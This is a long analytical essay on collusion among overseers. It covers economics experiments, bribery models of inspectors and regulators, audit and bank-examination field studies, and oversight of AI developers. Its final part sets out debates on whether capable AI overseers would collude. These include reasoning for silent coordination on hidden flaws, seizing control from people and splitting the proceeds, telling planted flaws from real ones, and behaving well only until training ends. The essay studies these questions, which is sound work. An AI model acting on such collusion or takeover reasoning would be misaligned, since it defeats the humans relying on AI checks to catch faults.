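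When the seller has to offer both buyers the same terms, the buyers are in a stag hunt, and both do best by refusing together. Landeo and Spier (2009) found in *Naked Exclusion* that letting these buyers talk made exclusion less likely and led sellers to make more generous offers. But when sellers could offer the buyers different terms, they responded to the buyers' talking by turning to divide and conquer, and exclusion became more likely again. The leaders in Cason and Mui's game couldn't respond this way because the beneficiary's reward was fixed at 1 point, so their results may overstate how well messages work against an actor that can raise its offer.

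Landeo and Spier also replaced the human seller in some sessions with a computer that repeated offers human sellers had made in other sessions. Buyers who could talk to each other were more likely to let the rival be shut out when a person made the offer than when the computer did. They may have wanted to return a favour. If so, an auditor might be more lenient with a friendly manager who makes an offer in person than with one who sends the same offer by form letter.

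Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, asked whether it matters if the seller approaches the buyers one at a time. They had 198 students in Copenhagen play 20 rounds each, without communication. Each buyer received 500 points if both refused. If either signed, each received 165, and anyone who had signed also received the seller's payment. The seller earned 500 points minus its payments if it shut the rival out, and 50 if it failed.

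| How the seller made its offers | Rival shut out | Average payment when it was |
|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both, at once | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers, at once | 59% | 254 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer secret | 74% | 261 |

Offering the buyers different terms made no significant difference on its own, but approaching them in turn did. Boone and colleagues suggest that buyers who decide at the same moment can still hope to refuse together, whereas a first buyer who signs settles the outcome before the second has a choice. They recommend that competition authorities be especially suspicious of exclusive contracts that a firm has staggered over time. The same advice would apply to anyone reviewing a company's dealings with its overseers.

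Sellers did much worse than theory had predicted. In theory, a seller can always win over the second buyer with 336 points and still profit, so the first buyer's refusal should be useless and the first buyer should sign for almost nothing. In the experiment, first buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less, and the average offer to them was more than 180.

First buyers had a financial reason to refuse. After a first refusal, sellers often offered the second buyer too little, and second buyers turned down even offers above 335 points between a quarter and a third of the time. The rival therefore entered the market after about half of all first refusals. A first buyer who refused could expect roughly 330 points if the offer was public and 355 if it was secret, so refusing was the better choice unless the seller offered more than about 165 points in public or 190 in secret. An overseer who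 turns down the first bribe may likewise be wrong to assume that a colleague will take the next one.

It is less clear whether secrecy helps the actor. In the working-paper version of *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2008) found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival at a profit. Boone and colleagues found that secrecy had no significant effect when the seller approached buyers one at a time. In an earlier set of their sessions, though, this approach had worked only if the first offer was secret. The students in those sessions had already played the version with equal offers, and may have grown used to refusing together.

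Boone and colleagues cite an experiment by Smith in which sellers succeeded less often when they needed more buyers to sign. This fits the earlier argument for a low alarm threshold, which forces the actor to win over more people. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) added a fourth player, the rival, whose earnings depended on the buyers' decision but who had no say in it. When the rival could write to the buyers, exclusion became less likely and the seller's offers rose. The people living next to the chemical plant are in a similar position, and hearing from them might help the auditor and the inspector agree to object.

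### Choosing sides without an assigned leader

In all these experiments, the players are told who the powerful actor is. *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, by contrast, had eight players and no fixed leader or victim. Any two players could come into conflict over an indivisible prize, which went to whoever had more supporters. Each player ranked the other seven by loyalty and automatically backed whichever disputant they had ranked higher. The experiment varied how much players could see of each other's rankings and whether they could use a public chat.

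Alliances formed quickly, without prompting, and players built more of them when they knew more about each other's loyalties. Without the chat, players showed little sign of favoring the stronger side or trying to even out the winnings. With the chat, some groups came up with a rota in which players took turns at the top of everyone's ranking, so that all the supporters chose the same side, nobody had to pay for a fight, and the winnings evened out over time.

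The rota worked very well for the players. If the eight had been inspectors deciding which of two parties was in the right, it would have been collusion among overseers, because the winner depended on whose turn it was. Communication made the rota possible by letting people agree on a plan and expect others to follow it, which is also how it helped Cason and Mui's players. Cason and Mui's game had no public for the two players to cheat, so it could show only the benefits of letting them talk.

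### Small stakes and an honest message channel

The experimenters decided who could talk and whose identity to hide, so differences in behaviour are much easier to attribute to those rules than in the history of alliances. But the setting was artificial. Most of Cason and Mui's American students earned between $25 and $40 for about 50 rounds, or 50 to 80 cents a round. An inspector who challenges a large company may lose a career, and might need much more than a colleague's promise before doing so. The harm from a faulty plant is also larger than the losses in the laboratory, so we cannot tell from the experiments whether higher stakes would make joint resistance more or less common. The experiments also did not test people with professional reputations or legal duties to report what they find.

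The players also knew exactly what the leader had done and what everyone could lose. Real overseers often disagree about whether there is anything to resist, and a one-word promise would not settle that disagreement. They would need to exchange evidence, which these experiments left out.

The most serious gap concerns the messages. In their earlier experiment, Cason and Mui let some leaders read the other two players' messages. Players wrote different messages when the leader could read them, and leaders used what they read to choose whom to attack. Cason and Mui conclude that leaders have good reason to monitor such conversations, and cite as an example a Chinese rule that made microblog users register under their real names.

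No leader in these games could alter or invent messages. An actor who could do so might change a beneficiary's promise into a refusal, and the victim would then see the same two messages as in the 1,107 cases where only the victim had promised to challenge. Joint resistance was rare in those cases partly because most of the beneficiaries meant what they said, so a forgery might not work quite as well. It would still remove the information that victims relied on most, and neither player would know that the other had been willing to resist.

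## What studies of auditors, regulators and branches of government show

In the laboratory games, the experimenters chose the players and paid them all under the same rules. Real overseers are often appointed or paid by someone with an interest in what they report. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how to keep such overseers honest. Later field studies of pollution auditors and bank examiners measured how much their reports depend on who employs them and what incentives they face.

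### The price of an inspector's silence

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal, such as an environment ministry, wants to know something about an agent, such as a chemical company, but lacks the time or expertise to find out. It hires a supervisor, such as an inspector, who sometimes finds hard evidence and sometimes nothing. The inspector can hide evidence but cannot forge it. When the inspector reports nothing, the ministry can't tell whether the inspector found nothing or the company paid to have the evidence hidden.

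If evidence about the valves would cost the company 100 points in repairs, the company would pay up to 100 to keep it hidden. A secret payment is worth less to the inspector than it costs the company, because the two have to disguise it and neither can go to court if the other breaks the deal. If a payment of 100 is worth only 60 to the inspector, a reward of slightly more than 60 for producing the evidence makes honesty the better choice. If the ministry also has a one in four chance of discovering a cover-up and would then take away the inspector's job, worth 80 points, the inspector would lose 20 on average by hiding the evidence, so a reward of about 40 is enough.

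Heavier penalties increase the reward needed to keep an inspector honest. If the ministry adds a fine of 1,000 points to the cost of the repairs, the company will pay up to 1,100 for silence, and the reward has to rise to about 660 even before the inspector has done anything wrong. Tirole's principal may therefore prefer to give the agent weaker incentives, so that the agent has less to hide. The argument for large rewards also assumes that inspectors cannot forge evidence. If they could, they would profit from a large reward by accusing companies whose valves were sound, or by threatening to.

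The company can also pay the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to this case in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and found that the principal can ignore the problem if checking takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. Suppose a visit takes 5 points of effort and has a one in five chance of finding the fault. With a reward of 60, the inspector expects to gain 7 points from making the visit. The company expects to lose 20 from it, and a bribe of that size would be worth 12 to the inspector. The inspector therefore takes the bribe and skips the visit, but would have handed over any evidence found. Preventing this requires a reward of 85, or about 66 if a visit finds the fault four times in five.

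### Splitting the work between two regulators

A government can sometimes make collusion harder by dividing supervision between several regulators, even if every one of them would take a bribe. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, proved this for a particular kind of bribe. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, explains that when one regulator reports what it knows, it makes it harder for the other to strike a deal with the company, and it has no reason to care about the other's loss.

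A simplified example shows how this can save the government money. Suppose there is one piece of evidence about the valves and another about the pipes. The company would lose 60 points if either piece came out alone, but only 100 if both did, because some of the repairs overlap. Silence about the pipes is therefore worth 60 to the company if the valve evidence stays secret, and 40 if it doesn't. A single regulator who holds both pieces can ask for the full 100. If two regulators hold one piece each, neither knows what the other has found, so neither can ask for more than 40 and be certain that the company will agree.

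The table gives the total reward needed to keep the regulators honest, assuming again that they get 60 per cent of the value of any bribe.

| Evidence found | One regulator | Two regulators who make only safe demands | Two regulators who risk a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| Both pieces | 60 | 48 | 72 |

The saving disappears if a regulator asks for 60 and risks a refusal. A regulator whose demand is refused can still hand over the evidence and collect the reward, so it loses nothing by asking for more, and the government has to pay two people at the higher rate. Laffont and Martimort get their result when regulators make offers that the company would accept whatever its circumstances. Regulators might be this cautious if the company could expose a regulator whose demand it had refused.

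Such arguments also assume that the separated regulators will not collude with each other. Laffont considers this assumption the arguments' major weakness. Regulators who collude perfectly act as a single regulator again. A government can make collusion harder by giving the regulators different information, because each will then find it difficult to bargain with a partner who knows things it doesn't. But the same secrecy would also hinder honest overseers. Laffont also warns against letting regulators supervise each other, since they can then easily trade favours. He and a co-author found that developing countries tend to have more to gain from separating regulators but also more trouble keeping them separate.

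Laffont describes a different reason for dividing the work, from a model by Dewatripont and Tirole. Suppose a ministry can reward an investigator only according to the final decision on whether to close a plant. An investigator who earns a bonus if the plant closes has no reason to keep looking after finding a fault, because evidence in the plant's favour could only lose them the bonus. Two investigators, one looking for faults and the other for evidence that the plant is safe, will both search harder, though this too works only if they don't collude.

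Honest regulators also make mistakes, and the number of approvals required affects which kind is more common. Suppose each of two regulators wrongly clears a dangerous plant one time in ten and wrongly stops a safe one equally often. If both have to approve, 1 per cent of dangerous plants and 81 per cent of safe ones open. If one approval is enough, 19 per cent of dangerous plants and 99 per cent of safe ones open. Requiring both approvals (an alarm threshold of one, since a single objection stops the plant) is better when dangerous plants are common or do great harm. These figures assume that the regulators err independently. If they always make the same mistakes, 10 per cent of dangerous plants open under either rule, the same as with one regulator.

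### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. The High Court, which created the system, limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant, and a firm could lose its licence for filing false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (around $480 at the time), although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

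In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants for two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges rechecked a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

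Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked plants in both groups. The table shows approximate results for all pollutants, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the independent check | 56% | 62% |
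| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors under the old system tended to report readings slightly below the limit. For dust and soot from boilers, they placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and 7 per cent over it. The colleges found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant assigned to them than at a plant that had hired them, so the reform did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

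The plants' average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few comparison plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate by almost half. Plants had good reason to worry about honest reports because the regulator punished the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

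Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say whether random assignment, central payment or the surprise checks mattered most. They have some evidence on the effect of the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution fell during the first year and then rose sharply when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the bonus.

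The size of the bonus is hard to reconcile with Tirole's model. The best auditors earned only 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the worst, and a plant that feared losing its electricity could easily have offered more. Plants may have found it difficult to bribe auditors they hadn't chosen, or auditors may have feared losing their licences once somebody was checking their work. Much of the earlier misreporting may also not have involved bribery. An auditor who wants another contract and would rather not pay for laboratory tests can produce a false report without any secret agreement.

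The colleges that did the checking were also overseers, but they never audited plants of this kind, so they had no clients among them to lose. The researchers also ran the scheme for only two years. In a permanent scheme, plants would have more time to find ways around the checks, and somebody would have to keep the central fund independent of the plants that paid into it.

### Two examiners for the same bank

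American banks with a state charter answer to both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation or the Federal Reserve. State and federal examiners take turns examining most of these banks, with one examination every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Each examiner rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5.

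*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner treated the same bank under the same rules. The law sets the timetable, so a bank in trouble could not arrange for the more lenient examiner to come first. The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better. One of the researchers told American Banker that including weaker banks did not change the results.

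Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State examiners then undid part of this by raising ratings more often. Agarwal and colleagues' 2012 working paper reports that banks also disclosed more bad loans and lower profits under federal regulators, and held more capital relative to their risks.

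Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient a bank's state regulator was compared with its federal one, the more likely the bank was to be in severe distress later. This suggests that the state examiners were missing or excusing real problems, rather than that the federal examiners were too strict. The link could also partly reflect the local economy, if states went easy on banks in areas that were already heading for trouble.

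In 2012 the researchers wrote that capture by the banking industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. By April 2013 they found no support for corruption, including the theory that examiners went easy on banks where they hoped to work. They pointed instead to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy, and to differences in staff and money. An examiner who worries that a downgrade will stop a bank from lending to local businesses is not staying silent for personal gain, so the reward in Tirole's model would do little to change the report.

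The rotation also limits the stricter examiner's influence, because a downgrade may last only until the other examiner's turn. If a good rating required both examiners' approval, the stricter one could block it.

### Banks that choose their regulator

A bank can avoid a strict regulator by changing its charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, then one of the largest mortgage lenders in the United States, moved from the agency that supervised national banks to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the savings institutions it regulated. The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis cited company documents comparing how intrusive the regulators were. Countrywide agreed to a rescue by Bank of America less than a year after the switch. In 2010 Congress passed a law that abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and restricted charter changes by banks facing serious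 enforcement action.

Countrywide is a documented case of forum-shopping, in which an actor looks for the authority likely to treat it best, but it doesn't show that every bank that switched regulators did the same. Richard Rosen's *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), which studied switches in the 1980s and 1990s, found little sign that competition between regulators was lowering standards. Banks that switched tended to earn more without taking clearly greater risks, and some may have found a regulator better suited to their business. Marcelo Rezende's *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), however, found that regulators gave incoming banks better ratings than similar banks they already supervised.

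The two findings are compatible, because switching regulators can be good for a bank, and harmless on average, while the new regulator still has a reason to be welcoming. That reason matters more for oversight, since a regulator that depends on attracting clients can become lenient without a bribe or even a conversation. An actor that can take its business elsewhere doesn't have to offer its overseers anything, whereas the conditional bribes described earlier require a credible offer to each one.

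### When overseers belong to the same party

State and federal bank examiners answered to different governments, but separate offices offer less protection when the people in them share a loyalty. James Madison, defending the proposed US Constitution in 1788, expected Congress and the president each to guard their own power against the other, and wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties upset this plan almost immediately. Members of Congress depend on a party to win elections and advance their careers, so they gain little by defending Congress against a president from their own party.

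Levinson and Pildes conclude that the United States has two systems of government under one constitution. The branches compete much as Madison expected when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress, but they mostly cooperate when the same party controls the presidency and both chambers. The president then doesn't need to divide the overseers, because enough of them are already on the president's side.

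A high alarm threshold makes this worse. The Senate can remove a president, or bar a former one from office, only if two-thirds of those voting first agree to convict. At Donald Trump's second impeachment trial in February 2021, all 50 members of the Democratic caucus and seven Republicans voted to convict him. The vote was 57 to 43, ten short of the two-thirds needed.

Levinson and Pildes suggest giving more powers of oversight to the opposition party, wherever its members sit. The opposition has a motive to find wrongdoing in government. Germany's constitution, for example, requires the lower house of parliament to open an inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. In Britain, a member of the opposition chairs the parliamentary committee that examines government spending.

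The main reply is that party loyalty has never been so complete. David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that between 1946 and 1990 Congress carried out major investigations of the executive about as often when one party controlled both branches as when control was divided. Members of the same party also face different voters at different times, and may break with a president who has become an electoral burden. In October 2005 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 90 to 9 to ban cruel treatment of detainees, although the Republican president had threatened a veto.

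Mayhew's evidence comes from a period when both parties contained liberals and conservatives, so members had more reason to cross party lines than they do now. His findings are therefore better evidence that party loyalty varies than that it can be ignored. An opposition party can gain from false accusations as well as true ones, so it will probably make more accusations than a loyal party would, and more of them will be false.

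### Who oversees the AI developers

AI developers often choose their own outside testers, as firms in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, has tested models from more than one developer. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had cited its work in assessing o3 and o4-mini, and that Anthropic had cited it in assessing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tester with several clients depends less on any one of them. But it still has to compete for their business, and if its tests have a blind spot, several developers will share it. Two developers' use of the same contractor is not evidence that either wanted leniency. Showing that would take evidence like Countrywide's documents or Rezende's comparison of ratings.

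The European Union's AI Act lets public authorities choose some of the overseers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have more say over who checks them in other parts of the European system. Under the voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models, developers find their own external evaluators. A company whose high-risk product needs an outside certificate can choose among approved certifiers and pays the one it picks. The duties for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National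 Law Review, July 2026).

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that got rid of a troublesome auditor would break a promise but no law. An Illinois audit law gives developers less freedom to go without an auditor. But Gujarat also required its plants to hire auditors, limited how long the same firm could stay and penalised false reports. Those rules did little while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

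Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator inside the company can see much more than one who receives a finished model for a few days. But an embedded evaluator still needs the company's permission to be there, unless somebody else can appoint and protect them. An evaluator who hopes to stay has much the same reason to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor who hoped for another contract.

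## Arguments over whether very capable AI overseers would collude

Training may give AI overseers goals that their developers did not intend, and several overseers may all benefit from letting the same fault pass. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares people supervising such systems to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he suggests that the child might get the candidates to evaluate and criticise each other. He hopes that such "AI checks and balances" could protect people even if no single system were safe on its own.

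The candidates might instead agree to rob the child. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether AI overseers would collude in this way. They have argued mostly from first principles, because nobody has yet been able to try the arrangement with systems that are much better than people at nearly everything.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish, superintelligent systems (those far more capable than the best human experts). He published the argument in 2019 and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalls that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

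In Drexler's scheme, some AI systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find problems with them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the budget and milestones. Any of these systems might lie, but Drexler lists six conditions that make it hard for them to coordinate their lies.

| Condition | What a conspiracy loses |
|---|---|
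| Many systems must take part | Each extra member is one more that might refuse |
| A single defector can expose the plot | The others cannot carry on without the defector |
| The systems differ in training, role and objectives | Members gain less from the same lie and find each other harder to predict |
| Information flows through few channels | Nobody can propose a deal or agree on the details of a false story |
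| Each system makes one decision and sees little of what the others do | Members cannot reward loyalty or punish betrayal later |
| The systems do not share knowledge of their situation | No member can be sure that the others have seen the same opportunity |

Suppose an AI system has hidden a flaw in a plan that would benefit the AI overseers checking it. If they all stay silent, each gets 10 points. If any overseer reports the flaw, it gets 4 points and the silent ones get nothing. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation gives the best result only if everyone cooperates, and here cooperating means colluding. With two overseers, each should stay silent only if it is at least 40 per cent sure that the other will. With twenty, each has to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the others, so the need for unanimity makes collusion harder as overseers are added.

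If one objection is enough to stop a plan, honest overseers also have no need to coordinate, so stopping them from communicating does less harm. The drawback, as with two regulators who must both approve a plant, is more false alarms. If twenty critics each mistakenly object to 5 per cent of sound plans, and their errors are independent, about 64 per cent of sound plans will draw at least one objection. Someone then has to decide which objections are right, and that person may understand the plan less well than any of the critics do.

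Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to meet most of his conditions. Diverse critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives steadier results than one that keeps changing. That approach seemed more natural in 2019 than it does now, when companies sell agents that keep notes, work for hours and use the open internet. He also assumes that designers control what information reaches each system in training and in use, so a security failure could violate several of the conditions at once.

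The calculation for twenty overseers depends on their deciding independently. If they were identical copies in identical situations, they would all make the same choice. An overseer that understood this would know the others would choose as it did, so it would compare 10 points with 4 and stay silent.

### A city of sociopaths

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares mutual oversight among AIs to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children pay informers from a treasure chest. This arrangement can work only until the sociopaths can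 take the chest.

How much overseers would gain by colluding matters as much as the reward for informing. If a successful conspiracy is worth 1,000 points instead of 10, each of twenty independent overseers needs to be only about 75 per cent sure of each of the others, down from 95 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the temptation to peak when AI systems are close to helping people build a superintelligence that is reliably on humanity's side, because any system with other goals would then have its last chance to pursue them. If they are right, overseers could behave well for years on minor work and still fail at the most important task.

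They also think the overseer is hard to choose. It has to be capable enough to understand every trick the watched system might use, but a system that capable might itself betray the people relying on it.

### Colluding without a message

*On heterogeneous objectives*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2015, uses a small game to show how many routes to collusion a designer would have to close. Every day, each of two AI agents can try to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent stops the theft, it gains 1 point and the thief loses 2. Stopping a theft always earns a point, so one might expect that no cookie would ever be stolen.

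But suppose both agents reach for a cookie. If neither stops the other, each gains 1 point. If each stops the other, both lose 1. If only one intervenes, it gains 2 and the other loses 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the agents have several ways out of it. They could bind themselves not to stop each other's thefts. If they can't, repetition may keep them colluding: an agent that stops a theft gains an extra point today but ends the arrangement, which isn't worth it if the chance of another day is above one half. If they meet only once, they might collude by talking or by reading each other's reasoning. If a designer rules all of this out, Christiano thinks they might still collude just because each knows how the other thinks.

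The simplest case is two copies of one program in the same position. Whatever one does, the other does too, so either both gain a point or both lose one. A program that takes this into account lets the theft pass. An agent that treats its own choice as a guide to the other's should do the same even if the match is imperfect, as long as the chance of a matching choice is above two in three.

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. They say that an agent's choice cannot affect what a separate agent does, so it should stop the theft whatever it expects the other to do. Yudkowsky and Soares favour logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if its choice determined the result of every calculation like its own. They expect very capable systems to reason this way because systems that do so get better results when they deal with each other.

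Yudkowsky and others have extended the argument from copies to systems that different companies trained separately. It goes roughly like this:

1. There are many ways to reason badly and fewer to reason well, so systems reason more alike as they improve.
2. Each system can therefore predict the others fairly well. If it doesn't know exactly whom it is dealing with, it can model a range of possible partners.
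3. Each sees that the systems would all do better by taking control and dividing the proceeds than by serving people.
4. Each decides to collude if it expects enough of the others to do so. A system that planned to cheat its partners would be predictable too, and nobody would include it.
5. People are left out because they can't predict the systems well enough to know whether a promise is good.

When the systems have different roles, the first step is the weakest part of the argument. Two systems that reason the same way can still reach different conclusions if they have different goals or information, and Drexler wants designers to arrange such differences. Systems that collude without communicating also have to settle on the same plan. If a false report could take ten equally plausible forms, two systems that pick at random will match one time in ten. More capable systems might be better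 at guessing which form the other would find obvious. Staying silent is easier to coordinate than telling matching lies, so the argument that overseers would collude is stronger when they only have to overlook something.

The argument also assumes that each system believes the opportunity is real, that the others have noticed it, and that the others also believe it is real. Suppose the developers plant half of all the flaws that overseers find. Staying silent about a flaw is then worth half as much on average, and in the two-overseer example the confidence that each needs in the other rises from 40 to 80 per cent. This protection lasts only while the systems can't tell planted flaws from real ones.

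### Who would enforce the bargain

If the overseers all stayed silent and people lost control, the strongest system might keep everything for itself. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how the others could prevent this. The systems might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier for others to check, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted to represent their interests. People couldn't join such a project because they wouldn't be able to tell an honest design from a deceptive one.

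Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect other AI systems to stop trusting one that robbed people, just as people don't refuse to do business with a farmer because he takes eggs from his hens. They add that one AI may get so far ahead that it has no equals to check it, in which case a plan that relies on several AIs would fail even without collusion.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum post, doubts that AI systems will have these tools for coordinating. They may have no explicit list of goals to merge. Reading another system's code might reveal about as much about its intentions as a brain scan reveals about a person's. If similar training made minds cooperate, people should already be cooperating, since they resemble each other at least as closely as AI systems do.

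Timing is also a problem for collusion, because overseers would have to stay silent while people could still switch them off, and could build their trusted representative only later. When deciding whether to stay silent, each would have to rely on a forecast that the others would collude. Tools for inspecting minds could help people too, because a developer could ask several AI inspectors whether a system was planning a betrayal. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the developer couldn't tell whether the inspectors were honest, so the dispute would again depend on whether one of them would refuse to collude.

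The systems may not need much enforcement to collude, however. Like the plotters in Polborn and Polborn's model, they might join forces even if they expected to fight each other afterwards. Suppose two AI systems with unrelated goals each value control of the world at 1 and anything else at 0. If people are about to switch both of them off, each would rather get rid of the people and toss a coin for control, since the toss is worth 0.5. They would be indifferent only if each thought the other's victory was as bad as its own was good. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could give two systems such exactly opposed goals by present methods. But Drexler needs only a critic that gains more from exposing the plan it is reviewing than from joining such a gamble.

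### Whether training would produce colluders

Christiano wrote out the cookie game to explain a worry he did not fully share. He thought that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training AI systems, would work against collusion. The method makes many small changes to a system, each in the direction that would have scored better on the cases just seen. If a system lets a theft pass, a slightly different version that stopped the theft in the same situation would have scored an extra point, so training moves the system toward that version. The comparison leaves out the benefit of collusion, a partner that returns the favour, because the method holds the partner's behaviour fixed.

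Christiano states this as a guarantee that holds under simplifying assumptions. Let *B*ᵢ be the situation in round *i*, *f*ᵢ the system in that round and ℓ its loss, a score that training is meant to reduce. For any fixed alternative *f*′, the sum of ℓ(*f*ᵢ(*B*ᵢ), *B*ᵢ) exceeds the sum of ℓ(*f*′(*B*ᵢ), *B*ᵢ) by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. On average, then, the system will do almost as well as one that had stopped every theft.

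The guarantee applies to feedback on single actions. If developers instead reward an agent for the outcome of a long task, the agent can raise its score by doing another agent a favour that the other returns later in the task, and training may reinforce the exchange. Developers now train many agents this way, so the guarantee covers less than it did in 2015.

It also covers only what a system does during training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal may perform well in training to preserve its influence. Such a system would stop every theft until it judged that training was over.

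### The burden of proof

Drexler posted his argument on a forum for AI safety researchers in 2022, and Yudkowsky was among those who replied. Drexler pointed out that he claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems would work, while his opponents were making a claim about every possible arrangement, so an example of one that failed did not refute him. He noted that Christiano had asked for an explicit argument for robust collusion seven years earlier, and that Drexler himself had still not seen one.

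Yudkowsky saw some hubris in expecting to make twenty much smarter entities betray each other when all of them would do better by cooperating. In his view, they wouldn't need a brilliant strategy, because any alternative to the mutual betrayal people had planned for them would be enough. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem. Yudkowsky said there would be no formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector, but he cared about which systems developers could build with current methods in the time available.

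Yudkowsky expects future AI systems to find some way of colluding, while Drexler expects future designers to find some way of stopping them, and nobody has described either method. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky is much more open-minded about the tricks AI systems may discover than about the methods researchers may discover. Drexler's position seems right as an argument about what to study, since an unproved claim that collusion can't be prevented is a poor reason to stop looking for ways to prevent it. But a government that proposes to rely on twenty particular systems needs grounds for thinking that those twenty won't collude, and the burden of proof then falls on Drexler's side.

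Another participant objected that researchers have to choose between approaches, so they need to know how likely collusion is, and that copies of one model seemed quite likely to collude. Drexler agreed that designers must sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information. He suggested that designers could still deny copies a shared clock, so that they couldn't time their actions together, or rerun a copy from a saved state to see whether its account changed. He also thought researchers didn't have to choose, because oversight by several systems could complement work on making each one trustworthy.

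Someone else pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because large ones are harder to control, which suggested that more members make a plot easier. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both can be true, because a larger circle contains more potential recruits for a coup, which needs only enough supporters, but also more potential informers on a cover-up, which needs everyone's silence. Whether adding overseers helps therefore depends on how many of them must report a problem to raise the alarm.

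Yudkowsky also conceded that developers might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but he asked what good those systems would do before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler wanted to use them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so that people could build strong defences first. Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that worked on one engineering problem and set off an alarm if it began thinking about minds at all. AI overseers have to think about deception constantly, so on his view training them teaches them the skills they would need to conspire.

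David Dalrymple, who proposed the Open Agency Architecture, a design for a safe AI system made of separate parts that check each other's work, takes a position in between. He finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups. But in an unconstrained game between two players, he expects the chance of collusion to approach certainty as the systems become superintelligent. Such games include AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. If one debater agrees to mislead the judge, only one other system is in a position to expose it.

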